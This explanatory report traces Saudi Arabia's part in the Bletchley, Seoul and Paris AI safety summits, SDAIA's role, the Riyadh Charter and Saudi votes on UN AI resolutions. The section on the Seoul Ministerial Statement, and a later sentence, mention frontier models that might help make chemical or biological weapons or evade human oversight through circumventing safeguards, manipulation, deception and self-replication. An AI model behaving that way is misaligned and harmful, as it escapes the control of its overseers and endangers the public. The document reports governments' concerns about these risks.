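# Saudi Arabia at the international AI safety summits and in multilateral AI governance

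## Who speaks for Saudi Arabia on AI, and what it endorsed at Bletchley Park in 2023

Saudi Arabia was one of 28 countries that, with the European Union, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November 2023. The Declaration is a joint statement about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Governments agreed it on the first day of the AI Safety Summit, a two-day meeting hosted by the United Kingdom at Bletchley Park, north-west of London, for about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The UK government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), lists Saudi Arabia among the endorsers, who also included the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates. Saudi Arabia has attended every summit in the series since. It also votes on AI resolutions at the United Nations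 and hosts its own AI forums in Riyadh.

Saudi Arabia's representative at Bletchley was Abdullah Alghamdi, president of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), the state body that leads on AI. He holds the rank of minister and has a doctorate in computer science from the University of Sheffield, according to the Internet Governance Forum's profile, *H.E. Mr. Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi*.

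### SDAIA and the ministries around it

King Salman created the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) by royal decree on 30 August 2019. It answers directly to the prime minister, according to Saudipedia's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA)* (2025), and has three bodies under it: the National Center for Artificial Intelligence; the National Data Management Office, which writes data policy and checks compliance; and the National Information Center, which stores the government's data and used to belong to the Interior Ministry.

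Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs SDAIA. He was already its chairman, and deputy prime minister, when its *National Strategy for Data & AI* (2020) appeared. He has since become prime minister, and Alriyadh Daily's *SDAIA Spearheads Saudi Arabia's AI Transformation and Ethical Innovation* identifies him as both prime minister and SDAIA chairman. SDAIA answers to the prime minister, so he now chairs a body that reports to him. Ajel's *New Saudi center for artificial intelligence and national data management* lists eight other members of the original board. Four held security posts (the interior minister, the national security adviser, the chief of general intelligence and the head of State Security), and four held economic portfolios, including communications.

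SDAIA both promotes AI and governs it. It runs a government cloud and launched the Tawakkalna app during the COVID-19 pandemic. Its 2020 strategy set 2030 targets that include a place among the top fifteen countries in AI, more than 20,000 specialists and about 75 billion riyals (some $20 billion) of investment. It also writes rules and guidance, including a National AI Risk Management Framework, issued in September 2026, that gives agencies and companies a common method to identify, assess, treat and monitor AI risks (Elshaeri, 2026, *Saudi Arabia strengthens AI governance with unified risk framework*). The official who speaks about AI risk abroad therefore also has the job of getting AI adopted at home. This arrangement is common; the British science ministry, for example, has a similar dual role.

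SDAIA's statute gives it the lead on AI nationally, and on governance in particular, according to the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The Ministry of Communications and Information Technology (MCIT), under the minister Abdullah Alswaha, also represents the Kingdom on AI, and its work on industry and the digital economy overlaps with much of SDAIA's. Alswaha discussed an AI partnership with the British science secretary in February 2025, according to MCIT's *Saudi Communications Minister Discusses Expanding AI Partnership with UK Secretary of State* (2025). Later that year he spoke for the Kingdom at the G20's digital and AI meetings in Cape Town, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Affirms Commitment to Responsible AI Innovation at G20 Meeting* (2025). In July 2026 he headed the Saudi delegation, which included Alghamdi, to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, according to MCIT's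 *Saudi Arabia to Participate with Ministerial Delegation in Global AI Governance Dialogue* (2026).

The foreign ministry takes part through its diplomats. Saudi Arabia's permanent mission in New York speaks and votes in the UN General Assembly, and the Kingdom's permanent representative in Geneva joined the 2026 delegation. SDAIA officials also attend UN meetings. Okaz reported that its vice president, Sami Muqim, took part in General Assembly sessions in New York in 2025. Responsibility seems to depend on the venue. SDAIA handled the summit on AI safety, Alswaha's ministry handles meetings where AI is part of the digital economy, and diplomats cast the votes.

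The ministry and SDAIA were already sharing the work in 2020, when Saudi Arabia held the G20 presidency. Alswaha and the head of SDAIA were due to present the results of the digital ministers' meeting that July together, according to the G20 Research Group's *G20 Digital Economy Ministers Meet to Examine Digital Technologies* (2020). The presidency had held a Dialogue on Trustworthy AI in Pandemic Response on 1 June, where experts discussed the proper role of government in AI, as Ajel reported in *G20 discusses the long term vision for the digital economy*. The first section of the ministers' declaration of 22 July, published by the G20 (2020), covered trustworthy AI. The ministers expected economic, social and health benefits from AI, but also saw possible effects on jobs, critical systems, security and trust, according to the passage quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *G20 Highlights Importance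 of Digital Technology*.

The presidency's contribution was modest. The G20 had agreed its AI principles in Japan in June 2019 (the date is from CAIDP's *G20 AND Artificial Intelligence*), before Riyadh took over. The 2020 ministers restated their support for those principles and for a "human-centred" approach. They also collected examples of national policies under five headings, from research funding to international cooperation, as summarised in Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*. This kept AI on the G20's agenda and gave governments examples to copy, but it created no new principle.

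### What the endorsement committed the Kingdom to

A summit declaration is a political statement, not a treaty, so no parliament ratifies it, no court can enforce it, and a state that ignores it faces no penalty beyond embarrassment. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia is one of 28 countries to sign Bletchley Declaration* (2023) described the act as signing, and so did the British technology secretary, Michelle Donelan. But the text, which the UK government published as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), has no signatures and ends with a list of "the countries represented". In it, the governments state their intentions with the verbs "affirm", "resolve" and "encourage". Endorsement still has some use because it puts a government on record as accepting a description of the problem, which other governments can quote back to it.

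The governments defined frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". They also included narrow AI systems whose capabilities could cause harm, so a specialised biology model could qualify. Read literally, "today" means November 2023, when officials at the summit were talking about GPT-4 and its equivalents, and the definition covers many later models, including quite cheap ones. If the threshold instead rises as models improve, the definition always covers only the leading few. The governments did not say which they meant.

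The Bletchley Declaration describes two routes to serious harm. These are intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI system does something its makers did not want and cannot easily correct. The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems that amplify disinformation. People remember the text for its statement that there is "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". The governments attached no probability to this harm and did not use the word "existential", but Saudi Arabia did endorse the claim that the most capable models might cause a catastrophe, including by accident.

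The Bletchley Declaration also lists human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and transparency as matters that need attention, and names health, education, food security and the climate as areas where AI could help. It gives developers of frontier systems a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, to be met through testing and evaluation. This placed little burden on Saudi Arabia in late 2023, since none of the ten companies in the summit's session on safety testing was Saudi.

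Two lines of future work follow:

- identifying AI safety risks of shared concern and building a common scientific understanding of them as capabilities grow;
- building "respective risk-based policies" in each country, with more transparency from developers, evaluation metrics, testing tools and public-sector expertise.

The second line is heavily hedged. Countries would collaborate "as appropriate" and might differ according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". It sets no deadline and no duty to report, so it is hard to think of a Saudi policy on AI risk that would breach it. A document such as SDAIA's 2026 framework fits the wording, but a state that had never gone to Bletchley could have written a similar one.

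All the countries at the summit welcomed a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with an advisory panel drawn from participating countries, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). This became the International AI Safety Report. SDAIA helped prepare it for a second year running in 2026, according to Alriyadh Daily's *Saudi Arabia Participates in Drafting the International AI Safety Report 2026*.

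Saudi Arabia was not a party to the summit's more demanding text, a statement on testing. Ten countries and the EU agreed it on 2 November in a meeting with the ten companies, and the UK government published it as *Safety Testing* (2023). Those governments accepted a growing role in ensuring that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, before and after release, and planned to share results where they safely could. China, India, Brazil and the UAE were also absent. The statement covers those who attended one session, and there is no sign that Saudi Arabia was invited and declined, so its absence is weak evidence of Saudi views on testing.

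According to the UK government's summary, several unnamed participants suggested that existing voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal or regulatory footing. The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, judged that the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI would probably shape global governance more than the results of Bletchley. That seems fair, since a non-binding text would probably do little by itself.

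### What Alghamdi said there

No full text or recording of Alghamdi's speech appears to be public. Most accounts come from the Saudi Press Agency (SPA), the state news agency, or from Saudi newspapers that often work from its copy. These accounts are good evidence of who attended, whom he met and what message the government wanted to publicise, but poor evidence of what a speaker left out, because an editor may have cut it. Two papers that agree may also share a source. Some accounts overstate Saudi Arabia's role. Saudi Gazette's *SDAIA president engages with global digital leaders at UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023) referred to the country's "recent inclusion" in the UN's AI advisory board, although members of that body sat as individuals and did not represent their states. The same caution applies to most later Saudi statements on AI.

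On the first day, Alghamdi joined two discussions, according to Leaders MENA's *Saudi Arabian Official Participates in UK's AI Safety Summit* (2023). One covered unpredictable advances in frontier capability, including their implications for open-source models, and the other covered what scientists should do. These match two roundtables in the UK government's summaries, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The first group concluded that potential benefits don't justify rushing safety testing, and that nobody can withdraw an openly released model once it proves dangerous. The second wanted new designs that are safe from the start, with "non-removable off switches", and wanted the burden of proof to stay with the companies selling AI. The sessions were closed and only the chairs' feedback was livestreamed, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit Day one*. The government summaries attribute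 no view to any participant, so they don't show whether Alghamdi agreed with these conclusions.

The fullest account of Alghamdi's speech is Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023). One of its nine paragraphs deals with risk. In it, Alghamdi called for "a shared understanding of the risks" of frontier AI and for countries to work together. He then spoke of AI changing societies, economies and institutions, and said it might redefine the whole approach to education. He urged countries to focus on adapting to these changes and to experiment with the tools for doing so.

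Alghamdi then announced a screening system for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes, with accuracy of up to 92%, and mentioned work on detecting breast cancer. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many people with the disease the system caught and how many healthy people it wrongly flagged, and Saudi Gazette reported neither figure. In a group where 8% of people have the disease, a test that came back negative for everyone would also be 92% accurate. Alghamdi also cited Saudi participation in a World Bank digital development partnership, and Elevate, a programme with Google Cloud to train 25,000 women worldwide in AI skills. SDAIA had publicised Elevate a year earlier as a five-year programme at its own conference in Riyadh, according to PR Newswire's *The Global AI Summit Wraps Up in Riyadh* (2022).

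Alghamdi's reported speech closely matches the Declaration's passages on health, education and the digital divide, but overlaps little with those on frontier AI. The account does not mention misuse, loss of control, cyberattacks, biotechnology or safety testing. His line about risk came from the British organisers, who had published "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI" as the summit's first objective two months earlier. His use of it shows that he supported the agenda but reveals little about the Saudi government's own concerns. He also stressed adaptation, which is how societies respond to a technology that arrives anyway, whereas the Declaration's frontier passages are about what developers and governments should do before harm occurs.

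The setting partly explains this. Saudi Gazette reported that the minister gave the health examples in a session on sharing the opportunities of AI. According to the UK government's summaries of the second day, also titled *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the roundtable on opportunities covered cancer diagnosis, universal healthcare and skills programmes, so his example of retinopathy screening fit the topic. Leaders MENA's *SDAIA's Chief Affirms Harnessing AI for Humanity* reported that he also called for global responsibility for the safe and fair spread of AI, but in words too general to show which dangers he had in mind.

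His meetings on the sidelines were mostly about cooperation. Saudi Gazette reported that he met Donelan, and Arab News, citing SPA, listed four other meetings. He and Viscount Camrose, the British minister for AI, reviewed the Declaration and joint work between the two countries. He discussed advanced technology and Vision 2030, the Saudi plan for diversifying the economy, with Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister. Gabriela Ramos of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, talked with him about its recommendation on AI ethics. His conversation with Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch digitalisation minister, was the closest to governance. They discussed handling advanced AI within "a framework of international controls", but Arab News did not specify the controls or report any agreement on them.

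## The Seoul and Paris summits and the forums held in Riyadh, 2024 to 2025

South Korea and the United Kingdom hosted the second summit in the series in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Governments agreed on three texts there, and Saudi Arabia joined one. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, includes all three texts and the countries that joined each.

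### Three texts at Seoul

On the first day, the leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the Seoul Declaration and an annex on the science of AI safety. The same ten countries had agreed the statement on testing at Bletchley, and Saudi Arabia was again not among them. The Declaration is fairly general, but in the annex the leaders said they intended to share information about models' capabilities and risks "as appropriate", monitor safety incidents, and build a network of the public institutes that do this work.

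On the second day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued the Seoul Ministerial Statement. Saudi Arabia, the UAE and India joined it, but China, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not. The ministers were a larger and more varied group than the leaders, yet they were much more specific about severe risks.

The ministers at Seoul recognised that a frontier model could pose severe risks if it gave meaningful help to non-state actors seeking to make, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons, or if it was able or inclined to evade human oversight. Under evasion of oversight, they listed getting around safeguards, manipulation and deception, and "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a model copies and changes itself without human permission. The Bletchley Declaration, which Saudi Arabia had endorsed six months earlier, referred only to "issues of control".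 Saudi Arabia had therefore now accepted a far more concrete account of how people might lose control of an AI system.

The ministers also discussed risk thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations". An assessor first considers what the model could do without safeguards. If a model without its filters could guide a beginner through growing a dangerous pathogen, it would be over the threshold, and its developer would need to show that the filters and access controls worked. The ministers set no thresholds themselves. They planned to identify some with companies, academics and civil society, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. That summit's statement contains no thresholds.

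The ministers recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of potentially dangerous frontier models developed in their own countries. This meant little for Saudi Arabia, since almost all such models came from the United States and China. But the ministers also recognised a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models used in their countries, wherever the developer is based, and this does apply to Saudi Arabia. They planned to share evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines through "AI safety institutes or other relevant institutions", which could include SDAIA. As at Bletchley, they set no deadline and did not require countries to report.

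### Alghamdi's two messages in Seoul

Alghamdi's speech to the ministers addressed the summit's subject more directly than his Bletchley speech had. According to the website Bawaba AI, he explicitly discussed the safety of general-purpose AI and called for governments to prioritise safety assessments and strict protocols. He also committed Saudi Arabia to using the International AI Safety Report in its policies and in public campaigns about AI risk. These promises can in principle be checked, but his claim that the Kingdom was "leading in setting international standards to ensure AI safety" is harder to check because the account gives no example of such a standard.

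The same account doesn't mention weapons, evasion of oversight or thresholds, the most distinctive parts of the statement he had come to join. The Saudi press also said little about them. Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia joins global leaders at Seoul summit to advance AI safety* (2024) reported that the countries acknowledged "significant risks" but didn't specify them.

Alghamdi called for legal frameworks at a roundtable on open-source AI and open databases, which Arab News' *SDAIA chief calls for strong legal frameworks to mitigate AI risks* (2024) reported two weeks later. His most detailed request was for data protection law, although the headline suggests a broad demand for AI regulation. He wanted international standards for privacy and access to data, with room for local rules to reflect culture and economic conditions, so that data could cross borders more easily and safely. He also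 said that an open future would need "strong regulatory frameworks", but he didn't describe any rule for AI models themselves.

He praised open-source AI for speeding up innovation and making the technology more transparent. Arab News did not report him raising the concern from his Bletchley roundtable that nobody can withdraw a model once it is openly released. The omission is not surprising, since open models have an obvious appeal for a country that mostly uses models developed by others. Still, it leaves a gap between the severe risks in the Ministerial Statement and the privacy risks he discussed.

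### The companies, the expert panel and the institutes

Sixteen companies agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses severe risks and when it would consider them intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025), bringing the total to twenty.

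None of the twenty companies is Saudi. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the research organisation METR, tracks the companies and their frameworks. It includes two Emirati organisations: G42, which has published a framework, and the Technology Innovation Institute, which had not done so by December 2025. The official list, on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page, did not change between February 2025 and June 2026. Humain, the state-owned company that now leads Saudi Arabia's commercial AI effort, launched in May 2025, too late to have joined with either group.

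The absence of Saudi companies from the list means little, because the commitments are for companies that build advanced models and Saudi Arabia had few candidates in 2024. Still, IBM and Samsung are on the list, so a company did not need to be at the very front of the field to join.

Saudi Arabia's most direct link to the scientific side of the summits is the International AI Safety Report. The UK government's notice *International AI Safety Report* names Fahad Albalawi, a senior AI adviser at SDAIA, as the Saudi nominee to the report's advisory panel in its July 2025 membership list. According to his OECD profile, *Fahad Ali Albalawi*, he leads national AI governance initiatives and sits on an OECD expert group on AI risk and accountability. He seems a sensible choice, since he works on policies that the report could inform. Panel members are also supposed to promote the report's findings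 in their own countries.

The Saudi government has overstated what this role involves. SPA's account of the 2026 edition, carried by Asharq Al-Awsat, had a headline about Saudi Arabia taking part in "drafting" it. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that an independent writing team had full discretion over the content. SPA also presented the report as stressing the need to invest in safety research and coordinate internationally, though the report makes no specific policy recommendations. Through Albalawi's place on the panel, SDAIA saw the evidence on biological weapons and loss of control before publication and could comment on it. Because the report does not represent the views of the governments that supported it, this does not show that the Saudi government agreed with the findings.

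Bengio and colleagues also thanked a company called "HumAIn" among their industry reviewers. This may be the Saudi firm, but they did not give its country.

Saudi Arabia has not joined the network of safety institutes that grew out of the leaders' annex. Governments set up the network in 2024 and later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by Britain's AI Security Institute, lists the members in July 2026 as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya, like Saudi Arabia, had joined only the Ministerial Statement at Seoul, so staying out of the leaders' text did not bar a country from the network.

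Saudi Arabia's absence from the network probably matters more than the missing company signatures. The network has written guidance for outside evaluators on how to choose benchmarks, draw out a model's full capabilities and make results comparable. This is close to the work on testing guidelines that the Seoul ministers had planned, and much of it happens without Saudi Arabia.

### The Global AI Summit and the Riyadh Charter

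Alghamdi had told the Seoul meeting that SDAIA's own Global AI Summit would help develop "coordinated protocols to ensure AI safety". The third edition took place in Riyadh that September. The organisers counted more than 30,000 delegates, 450 speakers and 80 agreements (PR Newswire, *Global AI Summit Calls for Global Action*, 2024). However, the summit's main governance text was a charter on ethics, not a safety protocol.

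SDAIA launched the Riyadh Charter on AI for the Islamic World on 11 September with ICESCO, the Islamic World Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization, which has 53 member states. ICESCO had been working on the idea since December 2022, when its executive council approved an outline that also covered the metaverse. ICESCO's *Islamic World Artificial Intelligence Charter* (2024), a paper for a meeting of education ministers in Muscat, justifies the project by arguing that existing AI principles claim to be universal but neglect local culture, are too abstract to apply, and treat public and commercial uses alike. ICESCO wanted principles that came from Islamic values and that other cultures could also recognise.

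The first complaint is fair, but the second applies to much of ICESCO's own paper, which repeatedly mentions "risks" and preventing misuse but describes few of either. ICESCO cited the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles as an inspiration, and those principles include planning for catastrophic and existential risks from AI. When ICESCO explained the purpose of its charter, it left out that concern and concentrated on education, science and culture, which are its mandate.

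At the launch, ICESCO's director-general, Salim AlMalik, said AI might threaten human creativity and the originality of scientific research. He said the Charter covered privacy, human dignity, equity and solidarity, and would protect the central role of the family, according to ICESCO's *At the Global AI Summit* (2024). He also announced proposals for a committee to monitor AI and advise policymakers, and a plan with SDAIA to train 25,000 young people.

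All 53 ICESCO member states approved the Riyadh Charter at a council session in Tunisia in early 2025, according to Arab News' *Islamic nations back Riyadh Charter for AI* (2025). In December 2025, SDAIA and ICESCO signed an agreement to implement it, which ICESCO (2025) described as a step towards a unified ethical framework for its members. The Charter's principles include "reliability and safety", according to Zawya's *SDAIA, ICESCO to activate Riyadh Charter on AI across 53 member states*. In AI ethics codes, this phrase usually means that a system should work as intended and not hurt its users, a less demanding standard than the Seoul ministers had in mind when they discussed models that deceive people or evade oversight.

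At the same summit, Alghamdi signed another agreement with UNESCO's director-general, Audrey Azoulay, on the International Centre for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) in Riyadh. The Saudi cabinet had approved the centre in July 2023 and given it administrative and financial independence, and UNESCO's General Conference granted it "Category 2" status that November, according to Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia shapes future AI ethics through UNESCO-affiliated ICAIRE*. The September 2024 agreement put that status into effect.

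As a Category 2 centre, ICAIRE works under UNESCO's auspices but is not legally part of UNESCO, so its publications are not UNESCO positions. Despite its formal independence, ICAIRE is close to the Saudi government. Alghamdi chairs its board, according to Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center*, and he signed the agreement on the government's behalf. The UNESCO link gives Saudi Arabia a recognised place to convene people on AI ethics, but ICAIRE's founding did not create a body for testing frontier models.

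### The Riyadh Declaration at the Internet Governance Forum

In December 2024 Riyadh hosted the UN's Internet Governance Forum, an annual meeting where governments, companies and civil society discuss internet policy. Alswaha's communications ministry took the lead this time. The Kingdom announced the Riyadh Declaration on 16 December, at the start of the forum, according to MCIT's *Saudi Arabia Announces Riyadh Declaration for Inclusive, Innovative and Impactful AI* (2024).

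The *Riyadh Declaration* (2024), published by MCIT, uses "we" and ends with the words "Adopted in Riyadh in December 2024", but it is unclear who adopted it because it lists no countries or organisations. Saudi Arabia announced it before most of the forum's sessions had taken place. It is safest to treat it as a Saudi statement issued at a UN event rather than a UN agreement. The text describes the declaration as aspirational and "not legally binding".

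The short section on AI risk covers three problems: biased data can lead AI systems to discriminate against marginalised groups, realistic false content can spread misinformation, and inconsistent national standards can leave nobody accountable. The ministry's proposed remedy was quite ambitious, a "cohesive international oversight framework" with shared standards, audits and transparency. Audits would go further than Bletchley, where governments left most policy to national circumstances. But the closing list of principles contains only a promise to "promote robust oversight mechanisms" and does not mention audits.

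The document mentions none of the severe risks raised in Seoul. It has no passage on biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI systems, loss of control or the testing of frontier models, although Saudi Arabia had accepted language on most of these seven months earlier. Much of the text isn't about AI. It sets a goal of a secure digital ID for everyone by 2030, praises Absher, the Saudi government's identity and services platform, and discusses cyberbullying. Alswaha's remarks were mainly about unequal access to algorithms, data and computing power, along with fairness and errors that harm people.

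The Riyadh Declaration also warns about "unauthorized surveillance" and the excessive collection of personal data, and one of its principles supports policies against misinformation. It contains no commitment on freedom of expression.

### Paris and the missing signature

Saudi Arabia sent a more senior delegation to the third summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The foreign minister, Prince Faisal bin Farhan, led it on behalf of the crown prince, with Alghamdi alongside him, according to the Saudi Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *On behalf of His Royal Highness the Crown Prince* (2025).

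Alghamdi told a session attended by President Macron that the Kingdom had presented "a pioneering model" for AI governance, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025). As evidence, he mostly listed institutions and events, including the Riyadh Charter, ICAIRE, the Global AI Summit and a new Arabic-language observatory for AI policies and incidents in the Middle East. He also said that Saudi Arabia had published 65 policies on the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, the third most after the United States and the United Kingdom.

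That last figure is weak evidence of good governance. It measures how many initiatives a country has put in a database, and a funding programme can count for as much as a binding rule. A country with one strict, well-enforced AI law could rank near the bottom. The incident observatory could be more useful, because records of AI failures in Arabic would fill a gap. Its value depends on how many incidents people report and whether anyone acts on the reports.

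Alghamdi described the risks of inequality, bias and AI that serves only certain groups. He argued that including more people in policymaking would reduce them. Arab News reported no comments from him on thresholds for severe risk, although the Seoul ministers, including Saudi Arabia's, had hoped to prepare proposals for this summit.

The Paris summit's joint text was the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. Its priorities were access, jobs, energy use and avoiding market concentration. One short paragraph covered safety, in which the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary commitments made there.

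Saudi Arabia is not on the list of 60 signatories to the declaration on sustainable and inclusive AI that the Prime Minister of Canada published. The list consists of 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The UAE, Morocco and China signed. The French presidency's version, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (Élysée, 2025), has the same 60 names.

On 11 February the Élysée said more countries might sign in the hours after the event, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025), so the list may well have grown. The copy in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) includes many organisations but lacks Cambodia, which is on both government lists, so it could be an earlier version. On 12 February the Emirati newspaper Aletihad reported a total of 61 countries in *61 countries agree on 'open,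 inclusive, ethical' AI at summit in France* (2025), which could reflect further signatures or a different way of counting. Saudi Arabia is on none of the three published lists, though it could have signed late.

Among the countries missing from the joint statement, the United States and Britain drew attention. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* reported that Vice President Vance warned in Paris against "excessive regulation", while the British government cited the "national interest". The reason for Saudi Arabia's absence is unknown. The Saudi foreign ministry's notice and the Arab News report of Alghamdi's speech neither explain it nor mention the joint statement, but they came out on 10 and 11 February, perhaps too early to do so.

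Saudi Arabia was also less isolated than a comparison with the UAE suggests. Six of the 27 countries that backed the Seoul Ministerial Statement are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have no obvious shared objection. Disagreement with the safety paragraph seems an unlikely explanation for Saudi Arabia's absence, since the Kingdom had already accepted much stronger language in Seoul.

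## Saudi positions in the UN General Assembly, 2023 to 2025

Saudi Arabia's position is easier to establish at the United Nations than at the Paris summit, because UN records list the sponsors of each draft resolution and each state's vote. In 2024 Saudi Arabia co-sponsored both the American and the Chinese resolutions on civilian AI. It abstained in all five of the Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons and military AI between 2023 and 2025. Its position on a sixth text, about AI in the command of nuclear weapons, is unclear.

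### How the Assembly adopts a resolution

One or more states submit a draft as its sponsors, and others can add their names as co-sponsors until the Assembly acts on it. Co-sponsoring takes little effort, but a delegation has to choose to do it. At one committee meeting, according to an automatic United Nations transcript, the secretary displayed the names already registered online and asked any other willing delegation to press its speaker button.

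The Assembly adopts a draft resolution by consensus if no state asks for a vote. A government that dislikes the text or has no opinion on it can stay silent, so joining a consensus shows only that a state did not object strongly enough to force a vote.

When a state asks for a recorded vote, the UN publishes a roll call showing who voted yes, voted no, abstained or did not vote. Abstentions don't count towards the majority. Delegations may explain their votes, and these explanations are often the best public evidence of their reasons.

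Draft resolutions on military AI go first to the Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and includes all 193 member states. States vote there in the autumn and again in the full Assembly, usually in December. The vote totals differ slightly because some delegations miss one of the votes. Like the summit declarations, the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not legally binding.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

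The United States and 54 other countries submitted the first of the two civilian texts, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote on 21 March 2024 as resolution 78/265. It aimed to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that also supports sustainable development (Mishra, 2024, *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*). The Assembly also stressed human rights and made the quite demanding request that states stop using AI systems they cannot operate in compliance with human rights law, though nobody checks whether states do so.

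Saudi Arabia joined as an additional sponsor of the UN General Assembly resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), according to the record of the draft. More than 120 countries eventually sponsored it, including China and all six Gulf monarchies, so Saudi sponsorship is little evidence of particular closeness to Washington.

China led the second text, resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 1 July 2024. It concerns capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries develop and use AI. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, the Assembly called for knowledge sharing, funding and technical assistance to narrow the "AI divide", and asked the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties developing countries face. It also called for a fair business environment and lower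 barriers to technology. Saudi Arabia had a practical interest in this, since it needed American licences to import the most advanced AI chips.

China and 27 other states submitted the draft. Saudi Arabia again joined as a sponsor later, as did the United States, Russia and the UAE, according to the UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024). ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap* reported over 140 sponsors in the end. China's ambassador called the two resolutions complementary and described the American one as "more general". Saudi Arabia did not have to choose between the United States and China, because each sponsored the other's resolution.

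Both texts suited Saudi Arabia, which wants to buy, build and use AI. Neither deals with the dangers it acknowledged at the Seoul summit in May 2024, such as models that deceive people or evade human oversight.

### From the advisory body to the Scientific Panel

Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, a computer scientist at King Saud University and a member of the Shura Council, Saudi Arabia's appointed consultative assembly, sat on the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI. The Secretary-General set up the body in October 2023 with 39 members, who served in a personal capacity, and its work led to the UN's new AI institutions. Al-Abdulkarim's membership is presumably the "recent inclusion" that Saudi Gazette reported at the time of the Bletchley summit.

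The advisory body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), recommended seven measures. The first two were an international scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue between governments. The others were an exchange for technical standards, a network for training and capacity-building, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The members considered an international agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, but did not recommend creating one yet.

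Governments agreed to create the panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which the Assembly adopted by consensus on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future (resolution 79/1). These decisions were the Compact's most concrete results on AI. Most of the Compact covers other digital matters, including internet access, the digital economy, online safety and data governance.

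The President of the General Assembly submitted the draft of the UN General Assembly's *The Pact for the Future* (2024), and the Assembly adopted it by consensus, so there is no co-sponsorship or roll call to show Saudi Arabia's position on the Compact. Saudi Arabia accepted the Compact, but this is weaker evidence of support than its sponsorship of the American and Chinese texts. It is not established whether Saudi Arabia attached a statement or reservation.

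Eleven months later, on 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which set out how the two bodies would work. Both deal only with civilian AI.

The Scientific Panel has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. They review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and publish one report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This means they can describe a danger and the strength of the evidence for it without telling governments what to do.

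The Global Dialogue is an annual meeting of up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York, where governments and others discuss the panel's report and AI policy. The resolution lists seven subjects:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems;
- gaps in countries' capacity to use and develop AI;
- social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects;
- compatibility between national approaches to governance;
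- human rights;
- transparency, accountability and human oversight;
- open-source software, open data and open models.

Each meeting ends with a summary by two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, must also consult governments to agree "common understandings" on priorities. These will inform a review of the Compact, at which the Assembly may reconsider both mandates. The agenda includes safety, but the mandate does not require states to test models or report incidents.

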